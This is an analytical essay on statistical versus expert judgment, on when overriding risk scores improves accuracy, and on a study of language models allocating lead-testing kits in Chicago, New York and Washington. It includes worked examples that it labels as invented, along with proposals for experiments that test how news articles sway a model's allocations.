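| Random weights, same for all candidates (average) | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Equal weights | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Best possible weights for these candidates | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

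The weights came from the same range in both versions, so only inconsistency explains the difference between them. Inconsistency halved the correlation, a much larger effect than Goldberg's study would suggest. At the food retailer, the psychologists did about as well as weights that changed at random with every candidate, and all 10,000 consistent formulas beat the psychologists in both samples. At the financial company, 77% of them did.

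Yu and Kuncel conclude that the psychologists combined their own ratings very inconsistently, but there are other possible explanations. Between 23 and 30 psychologists worked on each set of candidates, and if each applied a steady but different standard, their pooled ratings would look inconsistent. The psychologists had also met the candidates and may have seen their CVs and test profiles. A psychologist who let one good story about a candidate outweigh the seven ratings would produce the same pattern as one who rated carelessly.

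Whether a language model weights evidence well is a separate question from whether it does so consistently. To weight evidence well, the model has to identify which evidence predicts the outcome and use it accordingly. A model trained on a great deal of text about lead poisoning may be able to list sensible indicators, as the doctors could with biopsies, and still combine them badly.

Dawes's results also make it harder to show that overrating a narrative does damage. If neighbourhoods with alarming articles do tend to have more lead, a model can give the articles too much weight and lose little accuracy. It loses much more if the articles have nothing to do with lead. Suppose a score correlates 0.6 with next year's test results, and someone adds an irrelevant indicator on the same scale. The correlation falls to 0.42 if the two are weighted equally, and to 0.27 if the irrelevant indicator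 counts double. Judging whether a model gave articles too much weight therefore requires knowing how well the articles predict lead, as well as how much the model relied on them.

### Scoring by averages

Recht argues that statistical rules win "almost by definition" once everyone agrees to judge predictions by their average success, regardless of any failings of the experts.

In his argument, *x* is the recorded data about a case, and *y* is 1 if the outcome happens and 0 if it does not. A judge makes a prediction *p*, and a penalty *S*(*p*, *y*) measures how bad it was. The judge sees only the recorded data, so cases with identical records get identical predictions. Now sort the *N* cases into groups with the same record. If group *x* contains *n*ₓ cases and the outcome happened in a share *q*ₓ of them, the average penalty is

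Σₓ (*n*ₓ / *N*) · [ *q*ₓ · *S*(*p*(*x*), 1) + (1 − *q*ₓ) · *S*(*p*(*x*), 0) ]

Each bracket contains the prediction for only one group, so the judge can minimise each bracket separately. The only fact about the cases in a bracket is the rate *q*ₓ, so the best prediction for that group depends only on this rate and the choice of penalty.

If 100 neighbourhoods have identical records and 30 turn out to be high-risk, the best prediction for each is 0.3, the group's rate, under a common penalty called the Brier score. The penalty is (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the predicted probability and *y* is 1 if the neighbourhood is high-risk and 0 if it isn't. Predicting 0.3 for each gives an average penalty of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for predicting 0.5. If the judge has to answer yes or no and is scored on the number of correct answers, the best policy is to say no every time, which is right 70 times.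 A judge who knows that 30 are high-risk and tries to pick them out will be right only about 58 times, because the records are identical.

Nobody knows the rates in advance, but if the future resembles the past, the rates in earlier cases are a good estimate, and a table of past rates is an actuarial rule. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that the choice of how to score predictions determines the best way to make them.

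Recht concludes that the contest was rigged, because the limits Meehl set on the question made it mechanical from the start. A doctor or a judge may care about benefits that the count leaves out, and the person affected by a decision cares more about his own case than about the average. Recht also worries that professionals who routinely defer to formulas will lose their skill, and he wants people to be careful about which kinds of discretion they take away.

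The argument is mathematically sound, but "rigged" overstates how much it explains. It shows that nobody can beat the best rule on the same data, but not that experts must do worse than that rule or that the formulas in the studies came close to it. An expert who estimated the rates well and applied them consistently would tie with the best rule, and the doctors who beat tested diagnostic rules were also scored on averages. Experts so often did worse because they were inconsistent or weighed the evidence badly.

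Averages are also easier to defend when dividing something scarce than when treating a single patient, who can reasonably say that he does not care about the average patient. A health department with 1,000 kits takes from one neighbourhood whatever it gives to another, and the number of poisoned children it finds is the total across all neighbourhoods. Dawes makes this point about university admissions. A committee that admits a student with a low score because of a special talent rejects someone with a higher score, who might have an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for. The online notes *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004) point out that a formula is explicit and public even when it is no fairer than a judge's discretion, which makes it easier for voters to control and for researchers to improve.

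Part of Recht's objection still holds despite this reply. His derivation works for any penalty, so a department could count a missed child as ten times worse than a wasted kit. But some aims cannot be written as penalties for separate cases. For example, a rule that every neighbourhood must receive some kits applies to the whole allocation, so an average over separate predictions cannot express it.

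### Scores that nobody has tested

Recht's theorem is about the best rule for a given set of data. It does not guarantee that any particular formula will predict well, especially not one whose author chose the weights by hand, as in the invented health department. Recht warns that a rule can have too few indicators, too many, or useless ones, and that records about people are full of gaps. Rules also go out of date as the population changes, and some medical risk scores stay in use for decades although they stop working well within years.

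The case for hand-made scores rests on Dawes, who recommended them for decisions where nobody can measure the outcome. In 1970 he proposed a point system for dividing fellowship cuts among University of Oregon departments. The committee told him that "you can't systemize human judgment", but adopted such a system six months later, after finding that it could not defend cuts made by intuition.

A better-known example comes from Denver, where the police wanted a new type of bullet and civil-liberties groups objected. The psychologists Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and asked ballistics experts to rate the available bullets on those aims. The policymakers could not agree on how much each aim mattered, so the psychologists weighted the three aims equally. They found a bullet that stopped an attacker more reliably than the existing one and was less likely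 to cause serious injury, and the city adopted it. This is good evidence for separating judgments about aims from judgments about facts, but weak evidence for equal weights. Dawes notes that all but eight of the bullets were plainly inferior to another, so any sensible weighting would have chosen one of the eight.

A hand-made score for lead testing, such as the researchers' own formula in the Chicago study, deserves trust only to the extent that it meets Dawes's conditions. Each indicator must predict lead poisoning and be scored in the right direction, and the indicators should not be strongly negatively correlated. The last condition can easily fail. If a department has already concentrated its tests where past results were worst, the neighbourhoods with the highest past exposure will have fewer untested children, and the ranking will depend heavily on weights that the score's author simply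 chose. Until someone compares the score with later blood tests, we can't tell whether a nurse or a language model that departs from it has made a mistake.

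## What it means to override a score, and when an override is justified

### The professor's broken leg

Even a well-tested score can miss a fact that decides a particular case. In the standard example, from Meehl's 1954 book and retold by Recht, an actuarial table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the table. A **broken-leg exception** is a rare, decisive fact that the formula leaves out.

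Nobody disputes the example, and Grove and Meehl warn against dismissing such facts as too rare to matter. Each one may be very rare, but if there are hundreds of different ones, together they could affect a good share of the people a formula covers.

Defenders of actuarial prediction dispute how professionals use the broken-leg exception. The original example is convincing because both the fact and its effect are nearly certain. Anyone can see that the professor is in a hip cast, and everyone knows that a hip cast restricts movement. When a parole board sets aside a forecast because a prisoner seems to have changed, both the change and its effect on his behaviour are much less certain. In lead testing, a comparable reason to override a score might be the demolition of a neighbourhood's housing last month, since no children would be left there to test. An article about derelict houses is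 a much weaker reason, because the houses may be empty or contain no lead paint.

The closer a predicted probability is to 0% or 100%, the stronger the evidence needed to override the prediction. The odds are nine to one that Glotz will go out, so a new fact makes staying in more likely only if it is more than nine times as common on the Fridays he stays in as on the Fridays he goes out. Similarly, suppose a neighbourhood's score gives it a 10% chance of being high-risk, and journalists write alarming articles about 30% of the high-risk neighbourhoods with that score and 10% of the others. An article then triples the odds, which raises the chance from 10% to 25%. That could justify sending some extra kits, but the neighbourhood is still probably not high-risk.

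Clinicians can rarely put such figures on their hunches, so Meehl, whom Recht quotes, wanted someone to count how often a clinician has been right when saying "This one is different." If the table has done better on those cases too, the clinician's feeling should carry no weight. A health department could do this cheaply by recording each departure from the score and the reason for it, then checking the blood tests a year later.

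### Counting the exceptions

An override can change a judge's overall accuracy only through the cases in which she sets the score aside:

change in accuracy = share of cases × (judge's accuracy on them − score's accuracy on them)

Suppose a score is correct for 70 of 100 neighbourhoods. A nurse sets the score aside for 20 of the 100 and judges those herself. She is correct for 10 of the 20, and the score would have been correct for 12, so overall accuracy falls from 70% to 68%. If she had been correct for 14, it would have risen to 72%.

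The nurse's overrides improve on the score if her 50% accuracy on those 20 neighbourhoods is higher than the score's accuracy on the same 20, even if the score averages 70% overall. If she is good at spotting where the score is likely to be wrong, it might be right on only 40% of the neighbourhoods she picks, and her 50% would be better.

When the prediction is yes or no, the nurse and the score cannot both be right if they disagree. In the example, she must therefore have reached the same answer as the score in some of the 20 cases. If she reversed the score's answer in ten cases and was right in four of them, she gained four correct predictions and lost six, which gives the same fall of two points. Reversing yes-or-no predictions improves accuracy only if more than half of the reversals are right.

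The break-even point moves if some mistakes do more harm than others. If missing a high-risk neighbourhood does ten times as much harm as sending kits to a safe one, changing "low" to "high" is worthwhile if such changes are right more than one time in 11. But this is a reason to lower the cut-off for every neighbourhood, including those the nurse has read nothing about.

Grove and Meehl argue that if clinicians were usually right when they departed from the formula, they would beat it overall. They don't, so their departures must usually be wrong. Grove and Meehl qualify this argument because many disagreements don't involve a broken leg, meaning a decisive fact that the formula leaves out. The clinician may have weighed the same facts badly or inconsistently. In many of the comparisons, clinicians never saw the formula's answer, so they could not have been deliberately overriding it.

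Suppose a clinician disagrees with a formula about 30 yes-or-no predictions. In five cases she has noticed something special, and she is right in four of them. The other 25 disagreements come from carelessness, and she is right in ten. Overall she is right in 14 cases and the formula in 16. Yet if her employer banned only the five deliberate exceptions, she would lose four correct predictions and gain one. Grove and Meehl therefore advise clinicians to accept that the formula generally does better, and to depart from it only when the exception is clear-cut. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested whether deliberate exceptions improve accuracy.

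### What interviews and irrelevant details do to judgment

The argument from experts to language models also depends on narratives making experts worse. Grove's finding that experts fell further behind the formula when they had interview material seems to support this. On his transformed scale, the formula's average lead was 0.224 in studies where the experts had an interview and 0.070 in studies where they did not, or about 22 and 7 percentage points around the middle of the accuracy range.

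But this is only a correlation across studies, like his results on training and experience. The studies with interviews may have involved harder predictions, such as how a psychiatric patient will fare, or used better formulas, so the interviews may not have caused any of the difference.

A study of parole in Pennsylvania, described in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993), has the same limitation, although its interviewers predicted very poorly. In 1977 and 1978, interviewers met 1,035 prisoners, had their records, and rated the risk each one posed. The parole board made final decisions in 743 cases and followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one. Within a year, about a quarter of those released had failed on parole. The ratings' highest correlation with any parole outcome was 0.06, while a formula combining three facts from the records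 reached 0.22.

Among parolees who committed new crimes, the interviewers' ratings of how violent they might be had a correlation of 0.27 with the seriousness of the crime, compared with 0.45 for a yes-or-no measure of past heroin use. The interviewers knew background facts like this one, and their ratings partly reflected them. The interview or a poor choice of weights could have made the ratings less predictive than heroin use alone.

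To isolate the effect of extra material, researchers have to add it themselves, as Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley (1981) did in *The Dilution Effect*. They asked some people to make predictions about someone from a telling fact, and gave others the same fact along with irrelevant details. The details made the predictions less extreme, an effect psychologists call **dilution**. Social-work students, for example, thought a client with worrying characteristics was less likely to be a child abuser if they also read some unremarkable facts about him. Some participants may have assumed that an experimenter would mention only relevant facts, as people reasonably do in ordinary conversation.

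The complaint about lead testing is that an alarming article attracts kits to the place it describes. Dilution is a different effect, in which irrelevant information pulls a rating towards the average. An irrelevant article about Northside, the riskiest neighbourhood in the invented town, should therefore lower the nurse's rating of it. If every neighbourhood had such an article and all the ratings shrank in proportion, their order would stay the same, but the kits would be spread more evenly. An experiment has to test for both effects.

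Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) came closer to testing the premise in *Belief in the Unstructured Interview*. Each student predicted two other students' grades for a term. The predictors had valid background information on both, including earlier grades, and interviewed one of them. Their predictions correlated 0.61 with the actual grades without an interview and 0.31 with one. Predictions based on earlier grades alone would have correlated 0.65.

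In some of the interviews, the person answering secretly followed a random rule, so the answers meant nothing. The interviewers did not notice, and they were as confident in their impressions as after a genuine interview. In a later experiment, people preferred a random interview to no interview. The interviewers could fit almost any answer into a coherent picture of the student, which Dana and colleagues call "sensemaking".

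This is good evidence that a worthless story can make a prediction worse, though the judges were students, not professionals. It doesn't show whether the interviewers gave the story too much weight or became less consistent. It also doesn't apply to all extra information, since examining patients probably helped doctors do about as well as diagnostic rules. Dawes and colleagues mention intensive-care doctors who predicted better than a scoring system called APACHE-II after examining the patients, though a later version of the system did better than such judgments. The second premise should therefore say that experts do worse with a narrative when they treat it as a better predictor than it is.

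### People who knew the score

Dawes and colleagues describe an experiment in which people tried to pick the winners of a baseball award. The researchers told them, correctly, that the candidate from the higher-placed team had won 70% of the time. Always following this rule would have given 14 right answers. Baseball experts and non-experts both averaged fewer than 14, and the experts did worse, apparently because their knowledge of baseball gave them more reasons to make exceptions and so they used the rule less often.

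Many risk assessment tools also let the professionals who assess offenders change the risk level that the score produces. Guay and Parent (2018), in *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk*, studied 3,646 people on probation or released from custody in Canada. According to Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, assessors in that study changed the level for 237 people (6.5%), lowering it for 144 and raising it for 93. For these 237 people, the new levels predicted reoffending less well than the originals. Guay and Parent found that raising and lowering the level had different effects, which a single average for all overrides does not show.

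Cohen and colleagues studied a much larger group, 259,571 people supervised by US federal probation officers between 2012 and 2017. A 15-item tool put each person in one of four risk levels. Officers changed the level for 10.6% of them, nearly always to a higher one. The researchers then checked who was rearrested within two years.

They measured accuracy by the **area under the curve** (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen person who was rearrested had a higher risk level than a randomly chosen person who was not, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1.

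| Reason for the override | People | AUC of original levels | AUC of adjusted levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy on sex offences | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policies | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Officer's discretion | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All overrides | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Most of the loss came from the policy on sex offences. Officers used it to move 93% of the people in that row to the highest level, which left almost no difference in level to rank them by. The policy worked almost like a fixed rule, and it partly reflected a concern with public safety that a count of arrests does not capture. The discretionary overrides are a better test of clinical judgment, and they caused a smaller but still clear loss.

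The discretionary overrides also do not look much like broken-leg cases. The most common reason officers gave was a drug or alcohol problem, which the tool already counted, so raising someone's level for that reason gave the problem more weight without adding new information. Officers had to justify each of these overrides in writing and get a supervisor's approval, but these safeguards did not make the adjusted levels more accurate.

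Officers watch high-risk people more closely, so if closer supervision prevents crime, a correct override can look like a mistake. Cohen and colleagues reply that the overall rearrest rate for people with overrides was 15.0% under both the original and the adjusted levels, but the two rates must match because they cover the same people. An earlier federal study offers better evidence. It found that people with overrides reoffended at about the same rate as others at their original level. The officers had most likely overestimated the risk, but supervision could also have hidden a real difference.

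Other studies have mostly found similar results. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) covers 21 studies of eight tools. In the studies that analysed people with overrides separately, the AUC was 0.674 before the override and 0.593 after it. *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI* (Parent, Bilodeau and colleagues, 2023) found no gain in accuracy among 597 young offenders in Québec, where assessors had overridden the tool in 32.5% of cases. In a study of 11,008 young people in Ohio, accuracy fell, but the drop was not statistically significant.

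*An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* reports that 94.1% of overrides of a tool used in Ontario raised the risk level. Decisive facts that a formula misses should sometimes lower the risk level. Assessors who nearly always raise it may be protecting themselves from blame, since the public is more likely to hear about a released offender who commits a crime than about one who was supervised too strictly.

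Overrides have also done badly in hiring. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that had introduced a test to rate applicants for low-skilled service jobs as green, yellow or red. Some managers often hired a yellow applicant when a green one was available. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who made more of these exceptions hired workers who left sooner. Some exceptions may have served a purpose other than retention. But if managers had been using their private knowledge mainly to find people who would stay, those who made more exceptions should have hired workers who stayed longer.

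Averages like these can hide a few people who override well. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, but the other 10% did better. The better judges seemed to make more use of relevant information the algorithm didn't have and to overreact less to striking events. Meehl's bookkeeping would help a court identify these judges.

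### When the score is wrong

Sometimes the score is wrong. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses an algorithm to help hotline workers decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. For a time, a technical fault fed the algorithm wrong data in some cases, so the workers saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that workers were less likely to follow the mistaken scores than the correct ones, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override the recommendation.

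The workers could read the caller's allegations and look up the family's history, so they could notice when something was wrong. The study shows that a person with access to the underlying records can catch some errors that an automatic system would let through. It does not show that the workers would have done better than a correctly calculated score.

A correctly calculated score can also measure the wrong things. *State Vulnerability Metric Overlooks San Francisco Neighborhoods*, by the San Francisco Public Press, describes the latest version of CalEnviroScreen, which California uses to score every census tract for pollution and social disadvantage. Tracts in the top 25% get priority for grants from the state's climate programme. A preliminary list based on the new scores left out Chinatown, the Mission and much of the South of Market district, although many people there live in tiny rented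 rooms with mould, mice and poor ventilation.

The index does not measure indoor air. It also uses averages for whole tracts, so a tract appears less deprived when wealthy people move into new towers, even if conditions for its older tenants have not improved. In one South of Market tract, the median income roughly doubled, but a 73-year-old tenant with asthma who has lived there for 15 years told reporters that the neighbourhood had not improved.

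We can't learn the tract's overall risk from her story, but the index might still be wrong about where she lives, which makes it hard to justify ignoring narratives. Her story is most useful as a clue that the index lacks an indicator. Crowded old buildings in other Californian cities presumably have bad air too, and reporters may never have visited them. An exception for San Francisco would miss those buildings, so adding a measure of housing conditions to the index would help more places.

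Álvaro Alvarado, who oversees the index at the state's environmental health agency, gave a similar reason for not using the city's own, more detailed air data. He said richer communities have the most data, so using local sources would favour them. He also opposed giving extra weight to densely populated tracts, because that would disadvantage rural areas. He accepts that the index is imperfect, and the agency wants the next version to account for gentrification.

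The cut-off is another problem. One Chinatown tract reached the 74.5th percentile, half a point below the cut-off. Researchers have found that small changes in the index's method move many tracts across the line, and they estimate that being on the list roughly doubles a tract's funding. The case for treating 74.5 and 75 alike doesn't depend on anything particular to Chinatown, so the state could do it for every tract. It could lower the cut-off, as one local campaigner proposes, or let tracts keep their place if an earlier version of the index included them. State officials object that this would spread the money more thinly.

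Dawes tested his point that an applicant admitted for a special talent may displace someone equally talented. His psychology department at the University of Oregon had decided to reject applicants automatically if their grades and test scores fell below a cutoff. He told the admissions committee that it would see only applicants above the cutoff, but secretly included some from below it who had particular strengths. The committee rated none of them highly enough to have any chance of admission. For each one, someone above the cutoff had a comparable strength.

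### What counts as an override by a language model

A language model that departs from a score may have given too much weight to a story, but it may also have made a quite different kind of mistake, or no mistake. Its departure counts as an override caused by a narrative only if four conditions hold:

1. The score was available to the model when it decided.
2. The model read the score correctly.
3. The decision departs from the one the score implies.
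4. The departure shrinks when someone removes the narrative and changes nothing else.

A researcher can satisfy the first condition by putting the score in the prompt. If the model looks up the figures itself, as in the lead-testing study, the researcher needs a record of what it found. To check the second condition, she can ask the model to list the neighbourhoods with their scores. A correct list is good evidence, though a model can copy a number accurately and still misunderstand it.

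The third condition requires an allocation rule, because scores alone do not determine how many kits each neighbourhood gets. In the invented town, the scores are 70, 65, 40 and 35. If the department divides 1,000 kits in proportion to them, Northside, which scores 70, gets 333 and Hilltop, which scores 35, gets 167. If it serves the neighbourhoods from highest score to lowest until the kits run out, Hilltop may get none. The researcher has to choose the rule beforehand and tell the model, or she cannot determine what counts as a departure.

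Most other explanations fail one of these conditions, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Explanation | Example | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data | The model never found Eastgate's test results | Supply the results and see whether the departure disappears |
| Stale data | The model used a table from five years ago | Supply this year's table |
| Misreading | The model took 30 cases per 1,000 tests to mean 30% | Ask the model to restate and compare the figures |
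| Different weights | The model cares more about untested children than the formula does | Remove the narrative, and the departure remains |
| Different aim | The model gives every neighbourhood at least 100 kits | State the aim explicitly and ask again |
| Narrative override | Riverbank gets more kits after an article about its houses | Remove the article, and the departure shrinks |

Several explanations can apply at once. If a model uses old figures for Riverbank and also responds to the article, removing the article would eliminate only part of the departure. The word "shrinks" in the fourth condition allows for this.

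An override can meet all four conditions of the definition and still be correct. For example, if the article reports that the city has just demolished Riverbank's housing, a good allocator should override the score.

### Randomising the narrative

The fourth condition calls for an experiment, because real articles do not appear at random. Journalists may write more about poor neighbourhoods, or about places where children have already fallen ill. If a model sends extra kits to the neighbourhoods with articles, it may be responding to something else about them. A researcher can avoid this problem by randomly assigning articles to neighbourhoods.

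In each run, the model sees one neighbourhood's score and an article, and says how many kits it would send. The researcher tosses a coin to decide whether the article is an alarming one about run-down housing or one of the same length about, say, a local football club. She uses invented names, so that the model cannot draw on what it knows about a real place. After many runs, she fits the equation

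*A* = *a* + *bS* + *cN*

- *A* is the number of kits the model sends.
- *S* is the neighbourhood's score.
- *N* is 1 if the article is alarming and 0 if it is about football.
- *a* is a constant, *b* is the number of extra kits for each point of the score, and *c* is the number of extra kits for an alarming article.

Here are some invented averages for the four neighbourhoods.

| Neighbourhood | Score | Kits with the football article | Kits with the alarming article |
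|---|---|---|---|
| Northside | 70 | 280 | 340 |
| Eastgate | 65 | 260 | 320 |
| Riverbank | 40 | 160 | 220 |
| Hilltop | 35 | 140 | 200 |

In this example *a* is 0, *b* is 4 and *c* is 60, so an alarming article has the same effect as 60 / 4 = 15 extra points on the score. If only Eastgate has an alarming article, it moves ahead of Northside, whose score is five points higher. Fifteen points are not enough to put Riverbank ahead of Eastgate.

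Because a model's answers vary from run to run, a single pair of answers is weak evidence. If the answers for one neighbourhood typically vary by about 40 kits around their average, 100 runs with each article would estimate the difference with a standard error of about 6 kits, and a difference of 60 kits would be too large to attribute to that variation.

Asking about one neighbourhood at a time also avoids overstating the article's effect. If the model had to divide a fixed 1,000 kits, any extra kits for Riverbank would come out of the other neighbourhoods' shares, widening the gap between them. But a department does have to divide a fixed supply, so the researcher might run that version separately and compare whole allocations.

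A third set of runs, with no article, would show whether irrelevant text dilutes the effect of the score. Suppose the model sends five extra kits per point of the score when it sees only the score, but four when it also sees the football article. The model has then become less responsive to the score, even though the article gives no reason to favour any neighbourhood. A large *c* would be a different problem, because it would mean that the model sends more kits in response to what the alarming article says.

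The researcher can't work out from these figures how much weight an article deserves without data on real articles and later blood tests. Suppose each extra point on the score predicts 0.5 more elevated results per 1,000 children the following year, and neighbourhoods with alarming articles average 2.5 more per 1,000 than others with the same score. An alarming article then predicts as much as 2.5 / 0.5 = 5 extra points on the score. A model would give the article three times the weight it deserves by counting it as 15 points, and would lose useful evidence by ignoring it.

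## The lead-testing study: what the models did and what it shows

Afane and colleagues did not randomise any articles. They counted a model as wrong whenever it disagreed with their own formula, so their results depend on the formula being right.

### The formula

The study covers 136 areas in Chicago, New York City and Washington, D.C. For each area, Afane and colleagues recorded how many children had elevated results per 1,000 tests, then looked for factors that correlated with this rate. One was the share of residents on public health insurance, mostly Medicaid, which covers people with low incomes, and Medicare, which covers people over 65. Its correlation with the rate was 0.63 in Chicago, 0.46 in New York and 0.41 in Washington. Two housing measures correlated about as strongly, at 0.62 for the share of rented homes and 0.59 for peeling paint. But many researchers had already studied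 housing, so Afane and colleagues used insurance in their formula instead.

They call the result the Priority Score:

*PS* = α*P* + β*U* + γ*H*

- *P* is the number of elevated results per 1,000 tests.
- *U* is the percentage of children who have not had a test.
- *H* is the share of residents with public health insurance.
- α, β and γ are the weights.

Afane and colleagues set α at 0.5 by judgment and derived the other two weights, β and γ, from the correlation between insurance and lead, but they describe this step in two incompatible ways. If the correlation is 0.6, their explanation gives γ as 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and β as 0.5 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.35. In the algorithm beside it, γ is the correlation itself, 0.6, and β is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2. They may have intended a third version, the only one whose weights add up to 1.

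| Version | Elevated results | Untested children | Public insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Algorithm | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Weights that add up to 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Insurance counts for slightly less than untested children in the first version and for three times as much in the second. Dawes showed that rough weights often work well, but his indicators were all on a common scale. Afane and colleagues don't say how they scaled theirs, and they describe *H* as a ratio in one place and as a percentage in another. With the weights from the explanation, a Chicago neighbourhood with 5 elevated results per 1,000 tests and 46% of residents on public insurance gets 2.5 points from its lead results. Insurance adds 13.8 points if it is entered as a percentage but only 0.14 if it is entered as a ratio. The top area in each city scores exactly 10, so they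 must have rescaled something, but they don't explain what or how.

These gaps don't make the whole ranking wrong. Englewood and West Englewood have the highest rates of elevated results in Chicago and nearly the highest shares of public insurance, so most sensible weights would put both near the top. In New York, by contrast, Greenpoint has the highest rate of elevated results, but only 22% of its residents have public insurance, so its rank could depend heavily on the weights.

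### What the models recommended

Afane and colleagues gave the same prompt to ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 in two modes each, and to Gemini 2.5 Flash in one. They asked for a ranked list of neighbourhoods, with a number of kits for each. The table shows each configuration's top three neighbourhoods and the number of kits it assigned to each. Choices in bold are also in the researchers' own top three for that city.

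| Configuration | Chicago | New York City | Washington, D.C. | Matches | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5, deep research | **Austin** 150, **Englewood** 110, North Lawndale 90 | **Borough Park** 170, Williamsburg–Bushwick 135, Hunts Point–Mott Haven 120 | **20020** 180, **20011** 180, **20002** 140 | 6 of 9 | 19.6 |
| ChatGPT 5, agent mode | South Lawndale 120, **Austin** 112, **Englewood** 96 | **Greenpoint** 49, Williamsburg–Bushwick 31, East New York 30 | **20020** 110, **20011** 107, 20019 85 | 5 of 9 | 23.0 |
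| Claude 4.5, deep research | **Austin** 100, West Garfield Park 75, Humboldt Park 70 | **Greenpoint** 120, **Borough Park** 100, Hunts Point–Mott Haven 90 | 20032 150, 20019 150, 20010 100 | 3 of 9 | 11.8 |
| Claude 4.5, extended thinking | West Garfield Park 100, **Austin** 100, **Englewood** 100 | **Bedford-Stuyvesant** 100, Mott Haven 80, East Harlem 80 | **20011** 120, **20020** 100, 20032 100 | 5 of 9 | 2.6 |
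| Gemini 2.5 Flash, deep research | North Lawndale 112, **Englewood** 112, West Garfield Park 107 | Hunts Point–Mott Haven 95, High Bridge–Morrisania 88, Crotona–Tremont 79 | 20032 255, 20019 250, **20002** 150 | 2 of 9 | 3.1 |

Afane and colleagues call the share of matches "accuracy". It ranged from 0.22 for Gemini to 0.66 for ChatGPT's deep research mode and averaged 0.46. Counting the matches directly gives 21 out of 45, or 0.47. Afane and colleagues' average is slightly lower because they cut their figures off at two decimals, turning six ninths into 0.66.

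A model choosing at random would score far below 0.47, so the models clearly found something relevant. Chicago has 77 official community areas, which *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?* (Nguyen and Lin, 2026) also used to study how models judge safety. New York's health statistics commonly divide the city into 42 neighbourhoods, which would leave 17 ZIP codes for Washington. With those numbers, random choices would match the researchers' top three about 4% of the time in Chicago, 7% in New York and 18% in Washington, or 10% overall. The models matched 53%, 33% and 53%, respectively.

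But almost anyone who knows a city can do better than chance. The D.C. Department of Energy and Environment's *District of Columbia Childhood Lead Screening Report Fiscal Year 2024* (2026) lists five ZIP codes that the city had picked for an advertising campaign about lead tests. Fourteen of the models' 15 choices in Washington were among those five. The researchers' top three are all on the list, so a random pick from it would match one of them 60% of the time. The models' 14 choices from the list matched 57% of the time. The models chose ZIP codes that officials worry about, but were no better than chance at picking the researchers' top three from among them.

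The differences between the models could also be due to chance. A score of 0.66 means one more matching neighbourhood out of nine than a score of 0.55. If five equally good models each made nine independent choices with a 47% chance of a match, the best would beat the worst by three or four matches on average, and the actual gap was four. Afane and colleagues conclude that longer research doesn't necessarily produce better priorities, because Claude's extended thinking mode did as well as ChatGPT's agent mode in about a ninth of the time. That is true of these answers, but there are too few of them to show which mode is better or whether extra time helps.

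In a few places, their commentary is harsher than their results support. They write that Englewood appeared in "a few model outputs" and typically ranked fourth to sixth, but four of the five configurations placed it in their top three. They say both ChatGPT modes put ZIP code 20011 second, but the deep research mode gave it 180 kits, the same as 20020.

### Agreement with a formula and accuracy

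The study measures **agreement**, meaning how often a model and a formula choose the same places. Calling this "accuracy" is misleading because nobody checked the choices against a criterion such as later blood tests. If a model had correctly spotted a problem that the Priority Score missed, the study would have counted it as an error.

Later figures for Washington allow a rough check. Afane and colleagues used results from fiscal year 2022, and the D.C. Department of Energy and Environment has since published results for fiscal year 2024, which ended in September 2024. The rates below come from the department's counts of children tested and of confirmed cases.

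| ZIP code | Children tested | Confirmed cases | Cases per 1,000 tested | In the researchers' top three? | Configurations that chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20011 | 1,968 | 25 | 12.7 | Yes | 3 |
| 20019 | 1,316 | 16 | 12.2 | No | 3 |
| 20002 | 1,222 | 15 | 12.3 | Yes | 2 |
| 20020 | 1,262 | 14 | 11.1 | Yes | 3 |
| 20032 | 888 | 5 | 5.6 | No | 3 |
| 20010 | 759 | 4 | 5.3 | No | 1 |

By number of cases, the top three ZIP codes in 2024 were 20011, 20019 and 20002. The researchers' list includes two of these. Against these three, the models would still have eight matches out of 15, but Gemini would go from one match to two and ChatGPT's deep research mode from three to two. The only difference between the two lists is that 20019 replaces 20020, and those ZIP codes differ by two children.

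Afane and colleagues say that ZIP code 20011 had almost twice the lead prevalence of the next area. In the 2024 figures, it has many more cases than any other, but nearly the same rate as 20002 and 20019, because more children there were tested. The 2022 rates may have been different. Still, leaving out 20011 would have been a bigger mistake for a model if the department wanted to find the most cases than if it wanted to find the highest rate. Very small areas can also top a list of rates by chance. In 20005, two cases among 75 children give a rate of 26.7 per 1,000, the highest in the city's table.

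The figures support one of the researchers' complaints better than the others. Three configurations chose 20032, where the rate was less than half that of 20011. Five cases are not many to base a rate on, and the city had included 20032 in its own campaign, but it still looks like a poor choice.

New York raises a different problem, because the definition of an elevated result has changed. The New York City Department of Health and Mental Hygiene's *Progress in Preventing Elevated Blood Lead Levels in New York City* (2024) counts children with at least 3.5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. It gives a rate of 21.7 per 1,000 tested citywide, and 15.3 even in the wealthiest neighbourhoods. Afane and colleagues say their New York data used a threshold of 5 micrograms. Their figures seem to follow that older definition, since they describe some neighbourhoods with rates below 3 per 1,000.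 A model searching the web could have found figures based on either definition.

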